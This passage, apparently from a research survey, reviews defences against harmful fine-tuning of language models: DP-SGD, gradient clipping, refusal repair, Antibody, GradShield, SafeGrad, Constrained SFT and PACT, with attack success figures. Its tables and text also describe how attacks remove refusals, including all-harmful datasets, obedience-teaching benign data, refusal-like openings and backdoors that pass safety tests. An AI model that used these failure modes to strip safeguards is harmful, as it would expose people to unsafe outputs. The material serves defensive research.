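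Private training can also make a model less truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science that were newer than the model's original training data. They then asked the model to write articles on these topics, split each article into single claims and measured the share that the real article supported:

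| Fine-tuning | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Private training lost most of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, and at ε = 8 there was no improvement on the AI articles. The differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant except on the AI articles at ε = 16.

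The private models made false statements about things they had failed to learn. At ε = 16, the model described AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves algorithms, as a first-person shooter game. The model with ordinary fine-tuning also made errors about AlphaEvolve, but described it as a tool for generating molecular structures. Ramesh and colleagues found that private models spread their predictions over more possible next words, which may make false statements more likely. On topics from GPT-J's original training data, private and ordinary fine-tuning gave similar results, so the noise didn't seem to erase what the model had already learned.

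*PrivMedChat* reports a smaller loss for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on medical conversations, but the size depends on the measure. ROUGE-L scores how much a model's wording overlaps with a physician's answer. The score rose from 0.133 to 0.163 after ordinary fine-tuning and to between 0.149 and 0.154 after private fine-tuning at ε values from 1 to 7. The private models therefore kept about half to two thirds of the improvement.

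On PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, the private models showed none of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning produced. The original model scored 55.4%, ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 64.2%, and the private models scored 53.4% to 55.4%. The original model answered "yes" to almost everything. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got 53% of the "no" questions right, while the private models got 5% to 12% right. *PrivMedChat* attributes this bias toward "yes" to the privacy noise, but the original model already had the bias, so private training probably just failed to correct it.

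### Why new skills lose more

The number of examples that share a lesson helps explain these differences. In the earlier formula kq√T/σ, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to k, the number of examples that push the same way. Thousands of film reviews all teach a model to separate praise from criticism. A fact that appears in five articles gets at most a thousandth of the signal of a lesson that 5,000 examples share. Mathematics problems require many different techniques, and a dataset may contain only a few examples of each.

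What the model can already do also matters. A model that can tell a good review from a bad one needs only a small change to give its answer in the required form. A weak training signal may be enough for that, but the model can't learn an unfamiliar fact from one.

This could make refusals harder to protect, because learning to comply with harmful requests may be more like learning a task the model nearly knows than learning a new skill. If so, as a provider adds noise, the model could lose the new skills the customer is paying for before the attack fails. This is only an inference, because the experiments above didn't measure refusals.

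### Clipping alone and full DP-SGD

Most of the accuracy loss seems to come from noise, unless the clipping limit is extremely low. The clearest evidence is a smaller experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, who taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch for 15 epochs. They kept the clipping limit C at 1 and changed only the noise level σ. With clipping alone, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per epoch, but with σ at 0.7 or above (ε of about 13 or less), it learned none, even those it had seen 900 times.

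The dataset had only about 580 sentences, so each sentence entered a batch often and a given ε required a lot of noise. Still, by the earlier formula, 60 copies of a fact could have reached a signal-to-noise ratio of about 110 at σ = 0.7 in the worst case. Dozens of poisoned film reviews also had less effect than the worst case allows. This gap between the worst case and practice helps DP-SGD resist some attacks, but it can also keep a model from learning legitimate facts.

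*Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning* (2025) compares clipping alone with DP-SGD for RoBERTa-base on film reviews, at three fixed clipping limits and with automatic clipping. DP-SGD had the higher prediction error at every checkpoint from step 50 to step 400. The gap was largest at step 50 or 100 and narrowed later, so the higher error was partly due to slower learning. According to the paper, clipping may also contribute to the final loss.

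A student course project from the University of Wisconsin makes the comparison on larger models, but its evidence is weak. Tao, in *Is Privacy Noise Helpful Regularization or Harmful Optimization Noise*, reports that Llama-3-8B reached 86.4% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.7% with clipping alone, 84.8% with DP-SGD at ε = 7.8 and 81.9% at ε = 3.1. Tao doesn't name the dataset or give its size, and recommends repeating the experiments "with measured results", so these figures may not be measurements.

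### Computing time and memory

Clipping accounts for almost all of the extra computation, because adding noise takes very little. Storing 64 separate gradients for a LoRA adapter with 40 million trained numbers takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. For full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model, storing them would take about a terabyte, even at two bytes per number.

Programs can avoid most of this storage by computing only the gradients' lengths, as *PrivMedChat* did. In the mathematics experiment, DP-SGD used about 1.5 times as much memory and time as ordinary training. A provider who uses clipping without noise would lose less accuracy but save little computing time.

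### Refusal examples in the training data

Providers sometimes mix refusal examples into a customer's data to protect the model's safety behaviour. A per-example limit also applies to these examples, and whether this helps or hurts may change during training.

Suppose a dataset contains 50 harmful examples and 10 refusals, with gradients in exactly opposite directions. The model initially refuses, so the refusals have short gradients and the harmful examples have long ones. Clipping shortens the long gradients, which favours the refusals. As the model begins to comply, the refusals' gradients get longer and oppose this change more strongly, while the harmful examples' gradients get shorter.

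Without clipping, the two groups balance once each refusal's gradient is five times as long as each harmful one, for example 5 and 1. With C = 1, a refusal's gradient can't count for more than 1, so the groups balance only once the harmful gradients have shrunk to 0.2. By then the model has learned the harmful examples much better than it would have without clipping. When harmful examples outnumber refusals, clipping could therefore delay the loss of refusals but make that loss greater in the end. These numbers are only an illustration, and real gradients wouldn't be exactly opposite.

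A single refusal example can have a very large effect when no limit applies. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned three chat models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each one for ten epochs on a single question about bypassing security checks, paired with a refusal. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal example |
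|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

When the harmful examples were mixed with a benign task, the repair lowered task performance by at most 0.2 points. The choice of repair example mattered. The researchers selected it from 256 candidates, and in a test on Llama-2, an example that refused to help with malware left the attack success rate at 16.4%. They also found that different refusals produced similar gradients, whose main directions were nearly opposite to those of harmful examples. This may explain why one well-chosen refusal can replace many.

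The experiment didn't include clipping or noise, so we can only infer what a limit would lose. Clipping alone would probably lose little here, because the refusal was the only example in the repair run. Clipping would only shorten the steps, and Adam would largely undo that.

A differential privacy guarantee that covered the refusal would lose much more, because it limits how much any one example can help or harm. At ε = 1, adding the refusal could raise a 1-in-1,000 chance of a reliably refusing model to at most about 2.7 in 1,000.

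Providers can avoid much of this loss because their own refusal examples aren't private. They can train on the customer's data with DP-SGD first, then repair the model by training on the refusals without clipping or noise. The privacy guarantee for the customer's data still holds, because later training that doesn't use those data can't weaken it. If the provider trains on both in one run, it could exempt the refusals from the limit, as long as customers can't add examples to the exempt set.

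Zhang and colleagues trained on the refusal separately, after the harmful examples. A single refusal mixed into thousands of other examples might have little effect even without a limit on each example's influence. Repairing the model afterwards doesn't prevent any damage the noise itself does to refusals, but it might reverse that damage.

### Protection or slower learning

A model that learns less from all its data also learns less from the harmful examples. If a limit only slows training, a provider could get the same protection by stopping ordinary training earlier.

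In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, an attacker could extract at least half of the planted email addresses and phone numbers that appeared ten times in the data after ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-1B. With clipping, they had to appear 50 times before the attacker could extract that share, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5, the attacker extracted none. All three runs used the same learning rate and number of epochs, but they weren't matched on task accuracy, so the private model may have revealed less partly because it had learned less. Slower learning is a less likely explanation for the effect of clipping alone, because the runs used a variant of Adam, which largely undoes a uniform reduction in gradient length.

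The comparison at equal task accuracy proposed earlier would help separate the two explanations. Suppose that after 400 steps, ordinary fine-tuning gives 85% task accuracy and 60% compliance with harmful requests, while clipping gives 70% and 10%. If the ordinary model also had 70% accuracy and 10% compliance after 100 steps, clipping has only delayed the same outcome. If the clipped model later reaches 85% accuracy with 20% compliance, clipping has protected refusals in a way that early stopping could not.

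The same comparison works for DP-SGD, but training longer at a fixed ε requires more noise at each step, so it may be easier to compare the finished private model with copies of the ordinary model saved earlier in training. Noise can also prevent learning, not just slow it. In the GPT-2 experiment, the model still had not learned the invented facts that appeared 60 times per epoch after all 15 epochs.

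The result of comparing private and ordinary models at equal accuracy could depend on how accuracy is measured. In *PrivMedChat*, matching the models by how closely their wording overlaps with physicians' would pair a private model with an ordinary one that had learned about half to two thirds of what it eventually would. Matching them by PubMedQA score would pair it with an ordinary model that had learned almost nothing and would probably have kept more of its refusals.

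## Defences that restrict harmful examples or the total change in the model

Per-example clipping applies the same limit to every example, harmful or benign. Other defences use knowledge about safety to reduce the influence of harmful examples only, or limit how far the model drifts from its original version. In published tests, several preserved most refusals with little loss of task accuracy, but none comes with a proof that it will preserve refusals.

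### Whether harmful examples have longer gradients

Clipping weakens harmful examples more than benign ones only if their gradients are longer. Hong and colleagues found longer gradients for some poisoned images in small classifiers. For language models, *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured the length of each example's gradient just before fine-tuning began. Harmful examples had longer gradients than benign ones after standard safety training, but shorter ones after the special safety training used in the Antibody defence.

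These two results have opposite implications for clipping. Suppose a batch of ten examples contains two harmful ones, and the provider clips at C = 1:

| Gradient lengths | Harmful share of total length, no clipping | Harmful share, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful 4, benign 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Harmful 1, benign 4 | 6% | 20% |

A tight limit gives every example the same influence, so the harmful share becomes 20% in both rows. This lowers the share after standard safety training but would more than triple it after Antibody's training. A provider who has already shortened the harmful gradients should therefore set C above the length of the benign gradients, or not clip at all.

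Some benign examples also severely damage safety. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* reports that 100 selected examples from ordinary instruction datasets made Llama-2-7B-Chat about as harmful as 100 openly harmful examples did.

### Antibody: weighting the examples in each batch

Antibody starts before the customer's data arrive. The provider trains the model on 4,972 harmful questions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. This training teaches the model to refuse. It is also meant to find parameters at which a small step toward the harmful answers barely makes them more probable, so that those answers produce small gradients. The provider also simulates a harmful training step and trains the model to keep refusing after it.

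During fine-tuning, Antibody recalculates a weight for every example at every step:

1. Compute how probable the current model finds the example's answer, and how probable it finds a generic refusal of the same request.
2. Use the logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities as the example's score.
3. Convert the scores in the batch into weights that add up to 1.
4. Multiply each example's gradient by its weight, add up the results and take the step.

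In symbols, with x for the request, y for the answer in the data and y_r for the refusal:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here π is the model's probability for an answer, and τ controls how much the examples' weights differ. The experiments used τ = 1. A model that still refuses assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores. If three harmful examples in a batch of 16 score −2 and the 13 benign ones score 2, the harmful examples together receive about 0.4% of the weight. If all the gradients had the same length, clipping would leave the harmful examples with 19%.

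Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, of which 20% were harmful and the rest were GSM8K mathematics problems. These are the harmful scores on 699 test prompts, along with accuracy on the mathematics task:

| Model | Harmful score, ordinary training | Harmful score, Antibody | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
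| Qwen-2-7B | 14.5% | 0.6% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.1% | 0.9% | 56.7% | 57.4% |

When the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 25%, Llama-2's harmful score rose from 10.7% to 27.9% with ordinary training but stayed below 1.3% with Antibody.

The search for short harmful gradients reduced Llama-2's harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Weighting the examples as well reduced it to 4.4%, and also training the model to refuse after a simulated harmful step reduced it to 1.2%. The weighting lowered accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%, but the refusal training recovered about half of that loss. Accuracy may have fallen because benign examples get low weights when the model still assigns their answers a low probability, and those may be the examples most important for it to learn from.

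The protection was weaker in other tests. When Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-2 for 100 epochs on general instructions, Antibody reduced the harmful score only from 39.5% to 24.2%. Antibody also began to fail when the learning rate reached ten times the usual value.

The weights offer little protection when every example is harmful, because they always sum to 1. If all 16 examples in a batch have the same score, each receives a weight of one sixteenth, as in ordinary training. The main remaining protection would then be the small gradients from the earlier safety training, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that even small harmful gradients can add up over many steps.

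### GradShield: removing examples before training

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, remove suspicious examples entirely. Their procedure relies on a good safety test:

1. Fine-tune the model on the customer's full dataset and test it. If it is safe, release it.
2. If it isn't, return to the original model and calculate how much a training step on each example would reduce a safety score.
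3. Remove the examples that would reduce it most, fine-tune the original model on the rest, and test both safety and task performance.
4. If the new model fails, change the threshold for removal and try again. If no threshold works within a set number of rounds, reject the job.

The safety score S is the difference between the model's preference for starting its answer to a harmful request with "I", as in "I cannot", and its preference for starting with "Sure". The harmfulness of an example x is then

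$$h(x) = g\big(\nabla L(x)\big) \cdot \nabla S$$

where ∇L(x) is the example's gradient, g is the optimizer's adjustment to it, and ∇S is the direction that raises the safety score. Since training moves against the gradient, a large positive h means that a step on the example would lower the score. The result depends on the gradient's direction as well as its length, while clipping considers only length.

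GradShield sets the threshold from the customer's own data. If the values of h fall into two clear groups, it places the threshold between them. Otherwise, it removes examples whose h is more than two standard deviations above the average.

The paper's theorem shows that, for a small learning rate, h approximates how much safer the finished model would be on average without that example. It doesn't guarantee a safe model. In practice, the paper calculates h with the original model and a single harmful request. The original model has not yet learned to comply, so each harmful example still has a noticeable effect on its score, even if many others teach the same behaviour.

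The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarize conversations. These are the attack success rates for datasets of 1,000 examples with different shares of harmful data:

| Harmful share | No defence | One round of filtering | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

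Summary quality was about the same with and without the filter. The attack success rate counts how many of 100 harmful requests get an answer with no refusal phrase, so differences of a few points mean little.

GradShield also worked on examples with no openly harmful content. Hu and colleagues mixed 1,000 benign examples with 100 conversations that teach obedience, like those in the 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues. The attack success rate was 75% without a defence, 53% after filtering with the safety classifier Llama Guard, 29% with OpenAI's moderation tool, and 1% with GradShield. GradShield still reduced the rate from 100% to 7% when harmful answers all began with "I can help with this" instead of "Sure".

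The filter fails if the model that scores the examples has already learned from harmful data, because harmful and benign examples then get similar scores. Hu and colleagues also do not cover backdoor attacks. A model with a hidden trigger could pass the safety test in step 1, and the provider would then release it without filtering. Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training, and every round of filtering requires another fine-tuning run.

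*Follow the Gradient* (2026) makes this kind of filtering practical for datasets of about a million examples by computing gradients only for the model's last four blocks of layers. Its gradient comparison reached an AUC of up to 0.865 in a test on emergent misalignment from insecure code. Filtering is less promising for ordinary benign data if thousands of examples each do a little damage, because removing them all would leave little to train on.

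### SafeGrad: removing the part of an update that opposes safety

A provider can also keep every example and correct the combined update. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, do this with a small set of safety examples, 100 by default. Each step proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the average gradient of a batch of the customer's data, g_user.
2. Compute a safety gradient, g_safe, from a batch of safety examples. It points toward making the model's predictions on them match the original model's.
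3. Check whether the two gradients conflict, which means that their dot product is negative.
4. If they do, remove the part of g_user that points against g_safe.
5. Add the safety gradient and take the step.

The correction in step 4 is

$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

If a customer's gradient has a component of 4 against safety and a component of 3 in an unrelated direction, only the component of 3 remains. Clipping the same gradient from its length of 5 to C = 1 would leave 0.8 against safety and 0.6 in the unrelated direction.

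Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples that mixed film reviews with harmful requests and compliant answers. As the harmful share rose from 5% to 25%, the harmful score after ordinary training rose from 35% to 54%. With SafeGrad it stayed between 3.3% and 4.4%, and average task accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% after ordinary training. Averaged over the same mixtures, SafeGrad reduced the harmful score from 53.1% to 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 45.5% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. SafeGrad worked as well with 20 safety examples as with 100. Its extra calculations nearly quadrupled memory use multiplied by running time.

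It is unclear how much of SafeGrad's protection comes from correcting the customer's gradient. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between that gradient and the safety gradient, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. It was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data were harmful. At −0.16, the correction shortens the customer's gradient by only about 1.3%. Either the small component it removes has an unusually large effect on refusals, or much of the protection comes from adding the safety gradient in step 5. The main experiments don't include a run with the same safety gradient but no correction, which would distinguish between these explanations.

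The corrected update only approximately preserves safety, and only on the safety examples in that batch. The experiments also used a variant of Adam, which rescales each parameter's update separately and can therefore reintroduce some of the change that reduces safety. Yi and colleagues didn't report harmful scores for datasets with more than 25% harmful data, so we don't know whether SafeGrad protects a model when every example is harmful.

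SafeGrad's test scores may also be somewhat inflated. Its safety examples and harmful training examples came from the same BeaverTails-based collection, and its test prompts also came from BeaverTails. Nguyen and colleagues found that commonly used training and test sets from BeaverTails overlap, and built separate ones for Antibody.

### Keeping answers close to the original model

Constrained SFT (supervised fine-tuning), a 2024 method, limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of an answer. Refusals usually begin in these tokens, and harmful fine-tuning changes them most. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 76.4% in four gradient steps.

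The method multiplies the gradient for each token of a training answer by a weight:

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + \left(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}}\right)^{\beta_t}}$$

Here p_old is the original model's probability for that token, p_new is the current model's, and β sets the strength of the limit. The weight is 1 at the start and falls as the token becomes more probable than it was under the original model. The experiments used β = 0.5 for the first token of the answer, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. When a token is ten times as probable as it was originally, its weight is 0.48 for the first token, 0.02 for the next four and 0.89 for the rest.

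This constraint can work even when every example is harmful, because it depends on the model's distance from the original and not on the other examples in the batch. A hundred harmful examples that teach the same opening words soon reduce one another's influence. Under clipping, each could keep contributing a gradient of length C as long as its unclipped gradient was at least that long. In the original tests, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and no benign ones led to an attack success rate of 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 4.6% with the constraint. The constraint also helped when the training data were benign conversation summaries, where the rate was 3.2% instead of 23.4% and the model's summaries were only slightly worse.

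A later test was less favourable. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, compared Constrained SFT with their own method, PACT, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 4,500 benign and 500 harmful examples for three epochs. The attack success rates below are for HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Task | Attack success: ordinary | Constrained SFT | PACT | Accuracy: ordinary | Constrained SFT | PACT |
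|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.5% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 56.0% | 80.9% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 95.0% | 45.5% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% |
| News topics (AG News) | 95.0% | 45.5% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 89.1% |

On mathematics, Constrained SFT neither protected the model nor let it improve on the original model's score of 56.6%. The batch size was two, so each run took 7,500 steps. The weights in Constrained SFT never reach zero, so a longer attack may have had time to overcome them. The safety result also depends on the test, as the same model's attack success rate was only 10.9% on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests.

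PACT protects particular words wherever they occur in the answer. It works as follows:

1. Give harmful questions to the safety-trained model and to its base version, which has had no safety training. Find the 50 tokens that safety training made most probable on average, such as "I", "cannot" and "provide".
2. During fine-tuning, run a frozen copy of the original safety-trained model on the same data.
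3. Add a penalty to the training loss that grows as the new model's relative probabilities for the 50 tokens move away from the frozen copy's.

Wang and colleagues first checked that these tokens affect refusals. Making them more probable in Qwen2.5-7B reduced the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, and blocking them raised it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens had almost no effect.

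Even a safe model is less likely to refuse once it has been given a harmful question and the start of a harmful answer, so the frozen copy is a poor guide on harmful examples. PACT therefore mixes in predictions that the copy makes without the question, mainly for the first tokens. This component had the largest effect of any, and on the news task it reduced the attack success rate from 51.5% to 10.5%.

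In the mathematics test, PACT also reduced the rate from 87% to 0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 86% to 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B. Wang and colleagues tested at most 10% harmful data. The penalty doesn't require benign examples, so it could in principle act on a completely harmful dataset. However, training on the harmful answers works against it. Even with PACT, the model's preference for the protected tokens gradually declined over five epochs.

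Both methods assume that the original model is safe, that the provider controls training, and that refusals depend on a few early or recognizable tokens. An answer can begin like a refusal and still help with a harmful request, and Nguyen and colleagues cite a fine-tuning attack that exploits this.

### Comparison with clipping and DP-SGD

No published study seems to compare any of these defences with DP-SGD or per-example clipping on harmful fine-tuning. The Antibody, GradShield, SafeGrad and PACT experiments compare their methods with ordinary fine-tuning and with other safety defences. Their scores can't be compared directly with those from the private training experiment by Hanke and colleagues, because that experiment used a different model and no planted harmful examples.

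As before, case (a) is a few harmful examples among many benign ones, case (b) is a dataset entirely from an attacker, and case (c) is benign data alone.

| Method | What it limits | Proof | Safety data needed | Cases covered | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-example clipping | Length of each example's gradient | For one step only | None | (a), in part | Many harmful examples with the same lesson; short harmful gradients |
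| DP-SGD | One example's effect on the probability of any outcome | Yes, but it weakens quickly for groups | None | (a), if harmful examples are very few; one promising test for (c) | Large groups of poisons; loss of new skills |
| Antibody | Weight of harmful examples in a batch | None for safety | 4,972 harmful questions with refusals and harmful answers | (a), tested up to 25% harmful | High learning rates; long training on general instructions |
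| GradShield | Which examples enter training | Only that its score approximates an example's effect | One harmful request for scoring, plus a safety test | (a), tested up to 90% harmful; (b) only by rejecting the job | Backdoors; a scoring model that is already unsafe |
| SafeGrad | Part of the update that opposes safety | None for safety | About 20 to 100 safety examples | (a), tested up to 25% harmful | None reported, but untested above 25% |
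| Constrained SFT | Change in the first five answer tokens | None for safety | None beyond the original model | (a), (b) and (c), each in some tests | 500 harmful examples over 7,500 steps |
| PACT | Change in about 50 refusal-related tokens | None for safety | Harmful questions and the base model | (a), tested up to 10% harmful | 29.5% attack success on one task |

The experiments with 25% or 90% harmful data also covered an attacker who supplies the whole dataset but includes benign examples. Such an attacker could leave the benign examples out, so a defence that protects the model at 25% might not protect it in case (b).

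A provider who also needs privacy could combine some of these methods with DP-SGD. SafeGrad's correction would be the easiest to add because the provider could apply it after clipping and adding noise. The correction would then use only the noisy update and the provider's own safety examples, which leaves the customer's privacy guarantee intact. The provider could include PACT's penalty in each example's loss, but clipping would then shrink the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the example's gradient. Antibody's weights are harder to combine with DP-SGD because each weight depends on the other examples in the batch. Adding one example would change every other example's contribution, so the usual amount of noise would no longer give the stated privacy guarantee.
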